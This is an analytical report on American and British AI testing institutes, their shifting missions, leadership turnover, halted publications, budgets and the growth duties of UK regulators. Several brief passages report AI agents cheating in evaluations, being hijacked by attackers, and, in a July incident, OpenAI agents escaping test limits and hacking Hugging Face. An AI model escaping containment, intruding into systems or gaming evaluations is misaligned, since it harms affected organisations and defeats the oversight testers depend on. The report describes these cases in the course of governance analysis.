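The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, wanted it to focus on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, which helps people identify AI-made content (Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*). Even then it had some interest in industry, and its staff talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies. When it formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed strengthening "American leadership in AI innovation" among the aims.

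In June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. The announcement, listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page, called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

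The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST had changed its main AI page by 30 September. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name puts "innovation" before "standards", but the centre's tasks barely changed.

### Why a standards agency without powers?

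Biden could not create an AI regulator without Congress, because only Congress can give an agency the power to block a product or fine its maker, and it had passed no general law on AI safety. But a president can give new work to an existing agency, and NIST was an obvious choice. It had recently published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and it had decades of experience getting rival companies to agree on how to measure things. Companies could also show NIST an unfinished model without giving evidence to an agency that might later fine them.

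In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for wartime industry, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

Because the centre has no powers, nobody in government or at the AI companies has to act on what it finds, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Federal pay rules are another handicap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a new PhD joining an AI company often earns twice the maximum salary for nearly all government employees, and a senior researcher earns at least five times that maximum.

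Placing the institute in NIST also put it inside the Commerce Department, whose stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. At the department level, the combined mandate therefore dates from Biden's presidency. Trump has added to the department's promotional work. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 recommendations, and the Federation of American Scientists counts almost two fifths of them as involving Commerce. Under the plan, the department is to promote AI exports as well as identify security risks.

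### Comparing the missions

The table compares the AI Safety Institute's aims with NIST's current list of CAISI's tasks. An older copy of that list, kept by Longterm Wiki, has the same wording on foreign rules and on work with other agencies, except that it uses "AI" where the current list uses "SI".

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI and CAISSI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Voluntary agreements to test their models | The same, and also "industry's primary point of contact" in government |
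| Risks | Risks of AI models in general, including fake content | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Standards | Guidance on reducing risks | Security guidance, voluntary standards, and US "dominance" of international standards |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with allies | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology |
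| Foreign AI | Not a main focus | Testing adversaries' systems for flaws and hidden influence, and tracking who adopts them |
| Other US agencies | Joint taskforce on national security risks | The same taskforce, and shared methods of testing |

An office can be industry's main contact without promoting the industry. A company that finds a dangerous flaw needs to know whom to call, and an office that arranges tests has to talk to companies.

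The duty to oppose foreign rules is much harder to reconcile with testing. If the centre published a finding that an American model gave hackers useful help, European officials could cite it in favour of stricter rules. The centre would then have to oppose rules that its own evidence supported. Staff who foresaw this would have a reason to soften the report's wording.

The focus on "demonstrable" risks could also narrow the testing. The mission's examples leave out AI systems that escape their makers' control, which had become a public worry by autumn 2026. But the list begins with "such as", so the centre is free to study them.

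The centre's leaders put promotion first when they described their priorities. In a March 2026 presentation to outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. The first three were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The last two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment partly covers protecting the public from American AI, but none of the five areas focuses on it.

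The work described in the same presentation was more balanced. CAISI was testing models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and measuring how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. For the hijacking tests, staff built a replica of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They had also published research on how agents cheat in evaluations.

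NIST was planning more promotional work, a set of workshops on what stops healthcare, education and finance from adopting AI. CAISI was supposed to use the workshops to choose evaluations that would lower those barriers. These evaluations could also serve safety, since a bank may decide not to buy a model if an evaluation shows it is unreliable.

### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell reports that Burns was still completing the paperwork and preparation for the job. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Burns was dismissed four days into the job.

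The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk". If that was the reason, the removal stemmed from the government's dispute with one company rather than from a wish to see the whole industry grow.

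Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on 30 June, became acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. It still had none on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

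### The halt on public reports

In May, the centre began to face limits on what it could tell the public. A few days after it announced three new testing agreements, its staff were told, without explanation, to take the page down (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a fight among Commerce officials who were building civilian partnerships with AI companies, national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing, and pro-industry aides who argued that any regulation could make America lose its lead.

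On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CISA was poorly equipped for this work because the administration had cut its staff by a third, as the Brennan Center noted.

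CAISI's mission gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so the order did not formally reduce its role. But CAISI already chaired a taskforce that included the NSA and CISA, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, first reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could continue its testing and work with other agencies.

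Losing the right to publish is serious for CAISI because it cannot compel companies to act. A regulator can change a company's behaviour with a fine, even without publicity. If CAISI finds a flaw that a company doesn't want to fix, a public report is its main way of getting customers or Congress to apply pressure.

The halt was not total. CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on 8 July, which NIST published as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A later NIST assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, describes in some detail how far the model got in turning a software flaw into an attack. NIST also has a news item about GLM-5.3, released in August. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although the model assessments since June seem to be about Chinese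 systems.

Members of both parties objected. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help American developers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the halt, the missing web page and the changes of director. Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was to study both and, where appropriate, publish its findings.

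### A testing framework kept from the public

The June order also led to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that companies were taking part in a process that could shape how they developed and released their models, while many of its details stayed confidential.

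Publishing test results carries more risk than publishing the rules. A report explaining how a model helped to break into a power company's network might help an attacker, but a rule about when officials may delay a release would be much less useful to one. Unless the rules are published, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike, which matters when the government is openly quarrelling with one of the main developers.

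In August a group of senators asked the administration for the standards it uses to limit access to models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). They argued partly on commercial grounds, saying that clear rules would preserve the incentive to build and use American models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued over the unpublished framework, alleging that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The refusal came from Cairncross's office. These events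 are evidence that outsiders would find it hard to check for corruption, not that anyone acted corruptly.

### A budget of $10 million

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding closer to $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years. On that basis, AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. It also has more than three times the staff.

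Congress also gave the AI Safety Institute about $10 million in 2024, so the shortage began before the promotional mission. The sum is still some indication of the department's priorities, since its $500 million award to SandboxAQ would pay for the testing centre for about 50 years.

The difference in resources may be affecting the results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have told the companies about other flaws privately. It has some very good staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Bills now in Congress would give the centre more money and a basis in law.

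### Moving closer to the White House

Two White House officials, Cairncross and the science adviser, Kratsios, are due to take charge of three senior CAISI staff. When the plan emerged in October, a White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI because coordination with Commerce had been poor, according to Reuters. Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

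Critics fear that political appointees could alter or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that the move might make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

The events of June support the hope for a more prominent CAISI, because a testing centre's independence does the public little good if nobody consults it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government restricted them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. Yet the tests apparently had little influence on the decision, which Transformer describes as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president.

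More money is less certain. The president can ask for it, but Congress sets the budget.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can work close to the head of government without being silenced. AISI published its unflattering results about OpenAI and Anthropic after it had moved to the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office. It seems to matter more whether those in charge let the testers publish.

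In early October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026)). The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead. Clayton is now responsible for both AI promotion and secret intelligence, and has direct access to the president.

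### Promotion, secrecy or presidential control?

Commercial promotion clearly shaped the centre's mission and the priorities its leaders described in March, but it explains the halt on reports less well. The centre kept publishing about the faults of Chinese models, as a promoter of American AI would want. But it reportedly dropped its findings on Chinese propaganda, which would have been useful to American companies competing with Chinese ones. Budd and the group of senators argued that openness would help American industry. The only official named in accounts of the order to stop was the National Cyber Director, whose main job is security.

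National-security secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the halt. A detailed report on a closed American model might help an attacker learn what the model can do and how to get past its safeguards. Anyone can download a Chinese open model and run similar tests, so a report on one reveals less, which could be why those assessments continued. But secrecy doesn't easily explain why officials removed a page about agreements they had already announced, or why they withheld the framework as well as the results.

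Presidential control could explain the removal of Burns and the new reporting lines, but it doesn't show what those decisions were meant to achieve. A president who wanted strict testing could use the same control to get it. The administration's aims have also shifted. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

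Some of the strongest pressure for growth came from the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council worked to override state AI laws and pressed for terms that suited the industry during the dispute over Mythos. An official like him could influence the centre even if its mission did not include promotion.

Of the three explanations (promotion, secrecy and presidential control), only promotion matches the aviation problem. Moving the duty to oppose foreign rules to another office might make the centre's future reports blunter, but it would not have kept Burns in the job or the May announcement on the website. Secrecy and presidential control seem to explain more of what went wrong in 2026. This judgement could change, because much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who took sides in the argument.

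### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. He had asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

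Using private auditors in this way resembles delegation in aviation, but with weaker federal enforcement. When Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, the agency could still refuse to certify the aircraft. An auditor hired under the accord can report a problem, but the report gives no federal agency the power to stop a release. CAISI's staff would be well placed to write the standards and review the auditors' work, but doing both properly would be difficult on a budget of $10 million a year.

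### The Federal Trade Commission can compel answers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A court can order a company to answer an FTC subpoena, whereas CAISSI's tests are voluntary.

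The FTC has no duty to make the AI industry grow, but it has faced pressure to consider growth. The AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. Trump had also dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Yet the FTC began its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, under the same president, so presidential control evidently doesn't always make an agency gentler with the industry.

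The FTC is not a substitute for a testing centre because it does not examine frontier models before release. It uses a general power over unfair or deceptive practices, usually after a product is on sale. To treat a practice as unfair, it must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits. That test suits a chatbot that leaks its users' data better than a model that might one day help someone make a pathogen.

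The FTC's power to act against deception could still give the White House accord some force. If a company told its customers that it would have an outside auditor by 31 December and then hired nobody, the FTC could argue that it had misled them. The agency has brought similar cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A company that made only vague promises would be harder to pursue.

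## How does the UK's AI Security Institute fit into a government that wants AI growth?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does research and advises ministers. Unlike the American centre, it has no duty to promote the AI industry or defend it abroad, but it has always been in a part of government that also had economic ambitions for AI. Since ministers moved it out of the growth ministry in July 2026, MPs have complained more about its lack of powers than about its place in government.

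### A taskforce with both jobs

AISI's predecessor had a combined mandate. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce meant both to make advanced AI safe and to help Britain build and adopt it. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which took over the safety research. The technology ministry, DSIT, kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities. The separation was internal, since one secretary of state remained responsible for both.

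Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the government prefers to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness said that AISI often talks to Ofcom and "complements the regulatory regimes". But Ofcom deals mainly with services that people already use, and although AISI may see a model before release, it can't block its release.

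In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some AI models before release, although developers had agreed at a summit the previous November to allow this. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*.

### The new name and the company agreements

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. DSIT headlined its press release "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change".

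According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the government had previously treated AI safety as the prevention of harms "whether accidental or deliberate". The word "security" suggests deliberate harm, and an MP complained about the change of remit in a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). But AISI kept working on accidental harms, and its most prominent warning since then, in November 2026, was about people losing control of AI. The change seems to have reduced the institute's work on bias more than its work on catastrophes.

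On the day of the name change, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services. In July 2025 the government signed one with OpenAI, covering possible investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services and more sharing of technical information with AISI. A partnership with Google DeepMind followed in December. The agreements weren't legally binding. They fitted the ministry's growth programme, which was set out in the response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. That response committed Britain to expanding its sovereign computing capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

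DSIT was therefore courting the companies whose models its own institute tested. There is no public evidence that a minister asked AISI to soften a result. It is more likely that the arrangement made ministers slow to turn AISI's findings into law. Kyle had said the government would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and make developers release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. By November 2026 Britain still had no law for frontier AI. A critic of combined mandates would predict this delay, but a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington might also have delayed, no matter which body did its testing.

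### Who does AISI answer to now?

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and merged DSIT with the business department to create the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He also returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The merged department took on AI growth, while AISI went to the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has a post in both departments and attends cabinet.

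AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, now seem to answer to Narayan in the Cabinet Office and, above Narayan, to the Prime Minister. When de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of the abolished technology ministry.

The move put some distance between AISI and the officials who look for investors, but its new home also favours growth. The Cabinet Office described the reorganised centre of government as "the engine room for driving economic growth across the whole country". Its drive to spread AI through the civil service also makes it a customer of the AI companies. That is probably safer for AISI than a wish to attract their data centres, but a customer has more reason to care about faults that affect its own work than about dangers that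 affect everyone.

The change of prime minister may have mattered as much as the change of department. Keir Starmer had said repeatedly that growth would rely in part on AI. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists Burnham's stated priorities as the cost of living, devolution and social care. A prime minister who depends less on AI investment has less reason to resent bad news from AISI. But no law would stop a successor from moving the institute again or closing it.

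Parliament has had some trouble scheduling a meeting with AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that covers the business department, complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that a request made in July was not confirmed until that week, and that AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The July upheaval may explain the delay. AISI did give evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Still, AISI is now outside the committee's formal remit, which is the business department and its associated bodies.

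### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its first report from that inquiry, on 18 November. The report starts with the economic case for AI. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade, and calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The MPs think that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that AI agents have damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems.

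They praise AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but point out that it "is not a regulator". It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety.

The committee identified ten gaps in British law and policy. The table lists them alongside what a research institute without powers can do in the meantime.

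| Gap | What AISI can do without new powers |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Measure risks, but not decide how much is acceptable |
| No legal right of access to models | Test models that companies share or publish |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Check claims if the company cooperates |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Study a company's internal systems by invitation |
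| No required safety evidence before release | Ask for evidence and advise on it |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Investigate incidents that it learns about |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Urge the company or ministers to act |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Test downloadable models, usually once they are already public |
| Poor liability and redress | Supply technical evidence |
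| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Very little |

A bigger budget for AISI would help with verification but little else on the list. Most of the gaps need legislation. The committee made recommendations on each gap and suggested that Britain may need to combine five approaches: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It is now collecting evidence on the convention, which it wants Britain to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

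### Who should be able to stop a model?

Closing the seventh gap means giving some public body the power to stop a company from deploying a model. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept, with research institutions informing its decisions. On that reasoning, the power belongs with a regulator separate from AISI, so that the people who measure a risk do not also decide whether the country should accept it.

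Others would give the power to AISI itself. The PoliticsHome article, for example, calls for a law to give the institute a statutory footing and regulatory powers. The argument is that this would be faster, since AISI already has the staff who understand the models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* complains that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but has no power to respond if the developer refuses.

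The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but not a regulator, so that companies continue to trust it. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* added to the pressure for a new body, calling for one "with teeth" that would cover the entire AI supply chain, as reported by Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

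A separate regulator would only partly protect companies' trust in AISI. Suppose AISI finds that a model gives substantial help with making a pathogen, and the developer disagrees. AISI would presumably pass the result to the regulator, which could then stop the release. Developers would know this before handing over the model, so they would be warier of AISI's testers than they are today. The separation would still be useful if AISI kept some research confidential and passed on only results above an agreed threshold. Ministers would have to define that threshold, which is the first gap on the committee's list.

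### What ministers have offered

In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already written to Narayan with a narrower question, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her letter followed an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

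Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the safety and security of the British people was the government's "overriding priority" and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This didn't commit the government to any particular rule. Two weeks later, ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

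In October the government proposed a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a bill that brings data centres and companies that run other firms' IT systems under security regulation. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

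The clause would fill part of the gap on access. But it reaches AI companies through the essential services that depend on them, so it is easier to apply to a model used in a power company's control room than to one that might teach someone to make a weapon. It would also give broad discretion to ministers who want AI investment as well as security. An independent regulator would have less reason than those ministers to waive an inspection during talks about a data centre.

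Smith objects that the clause came too late for Parliament to have more than about a day to scrutinise it, and that new rules might delay the foreign models Britain depends on. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law when companies made those choices, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial plans. Even if the EU's AI law explains the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it delayed or blocked four releases in every hundred. That could still be a serious loss if the four included the best model for finding software flaws.

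### Burnham and Reynolds on independent checks

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that humans had to remain in control of AI. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how well developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Finally, AI should be a force for good, and governments should get the most benefit from it while closing down the risks.

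These overlap with several of the gaps the committee identified, and Byrne welcomed them. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation before the G20 presidency, and none of them gives a British body the power to stop a model.

Within a week the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against part of what the committee wanted. He said Britain relied on the most advanced AI systems from the United States and should avoid measures that made them harder to get. Compulsory independent checks before release would be "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*. Reynolds preferred the existing system, in which bodies such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office enforce rules in their own areas.

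This is a serious argument, since Britain is a small part of the market for any American developer. If a compulsory test took six weeks, British banks and hospitals might have to defend themselves with an older model during that time while attackers abroad used the new one. The argument is weaker if the checks happen at the same time as American ones, or if companies already share the model with AISI and the law only requires them to keep doing so. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office are also a poor substitute for pre-release checks, because neither is responsible for assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

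Reynolds's and Burnham's positions were strictly compatible, because independent experts could check companies by agreement, which would satisfy Burnham's principle without the compulsion that Reynolds rejects. But the two clearly favoured different approaches, and the July reorganisation may have helped to make this difference public. Before it, one secretary of state spoke for both AI growth and AISI, and could have settled the matter in private.

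### Does AISI's letter show that it can speak plainly?

Burnham based much of his statement on a four-page letter that AISI had sent him the day before. In the passages he read out, AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. AISI was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement. It also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

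This is blunt for a government institute. Nothing in those passages reassures investors or mentions Britain's opportunities. The letter shows that the parts of government that promote growth couldn't keep AISI quiet, at least on this occasion. The American centre, by contrast, had been under orders since June to pause its public reports.

But AISI did not force the letter on a reluctant prime minister. Burnham said he had taken considerable advice before speaking and had already heard similar concerns from AI companies. AISI wrote on a Sunday. By Monday afternoon the Prime Minister's Office had a news story ready, and it published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) about ten minutes after the story. This speed suggests that the two offices had coordinated.

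The warning also suited Burnham, who had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and wanted other countries to join him. A letter like this would probably have appeared whether AISI can speak freely or only when Downing Street agrees, so it is weak evidence either way. The unflattering findings about OpenAI and Anthropic that AISI published in the autumn are better evidence of candour, though they show its independence from companies more than from ministers.

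A public disagreement with the government would be a harder test. Neither passage Burnham quoted includes a call for compulsory testing or a power to stop releases. If AISI's staff believe voluntary access is no longer enough, they would have to contradict the Business Secretary to say so. Civil servants in any department rarely do that in public. A statutory right to publish findings and advice without ministers' approval would make it easier and also protect the institute if a later prime minister found its warnings less convenient.

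## Do growth duties change how UK regulators oversee AI?

The system Reynolds defended leaves most AI oversight to regulators that Parliament set up for other purposes, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data. Most have a legal duty to consider economic growth. That duty is weak, and nobody has shown that it made any regulator treat an AI company more leniently. Ministers have put more pressure on regulators through letters, targets and appointments, and they now also plan to strengthen the duty.

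### What does it mean to "have regard" to growth?

Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires regulators to "have regard" to economic growth. In English law, this means they must genuinely consider it but can decide how much weight to give it. For example, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, might order a warehouse to switch off its AI-guided robots after one nearly crushes somebody. If HSE never considered the economic effects, the warehouse's owner might persuade a court to set the order aside. HSE could then consider those effects, decide that the danger mattered more, and issue the same order again.

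The growth duty applies when regulators set standards, give guidance, enforce the law and decide whether to investigate a company, but not when they conduct court cases. Any softening of oversight would be hardest to detect in decisions about whether to investigate, because regulators rarely announce investigations they decide not to open.

Under the Department for Business and Trade's statutory guidance, the growth duty "does not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or objectives". A regulator therefore can't fail to protect the public because a company is creating jobs. Nor should it ignore companies that break the rules, since they harm competitors that obey them. But in strategic decisions, the guidance allows a regulator to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that it would otherwise have rejected.

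The guidance also lists signs that a regulator supports innovation, including adjusting to the growing use of AI and regulating how people apply a technology rather than the technology itself. The second approach is sensible for a regulator of hospitals but suits frontier AI badly, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for. Regulators can depart from the guidance if they have good reasons and record them.

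### Who has the duty?

The duty already covered more than 50 regulators before its extension in 2024, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum for the Growth Duty statutory guidance*. Those that deal with AI include the ICO, HSE, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services. *The Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017* also applies the duty to some of ministers' powers, including those in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses those powers on ministers' behalf. The duty doesn't cover local authorities, the main financial regulators or the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

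*The Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) (Amendment) Order 2024* extended the growth duty to Ofcom, Ofgem (energy) and Ofwat (water), but exempted Ofcom's online safety work, which covers some harms from chatbots and AI-made images. Ministers presumably wanted to let Ofcom get a new system running first. The order set the exemption to expire automatically at the end of 5 April 2026, and its expiry may be the most important recent change to the duty for AI.

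### The financial and data protection duties

Parliament has given other regulators differently worded duties. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, a secondary objective of helping the economy grow and compete internationally. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the Information Commissioner to consider the desirability of promoting innovation.

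| Duty | Regulators | What they must do | How it ranks against protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 108 growth duty | Most national regulators | Consider the desirability of promoting growth | The regulator decides |
| Competitiveness and growth objective, 2023 | FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority | Advance growth and competitiveness as far as reasonably possible | Below their main objectives |
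| Innovation duty, 2025 | Information Commissioner | Consider innovation and competition, where relevant | Below a principal objective of protecting data and public trust |

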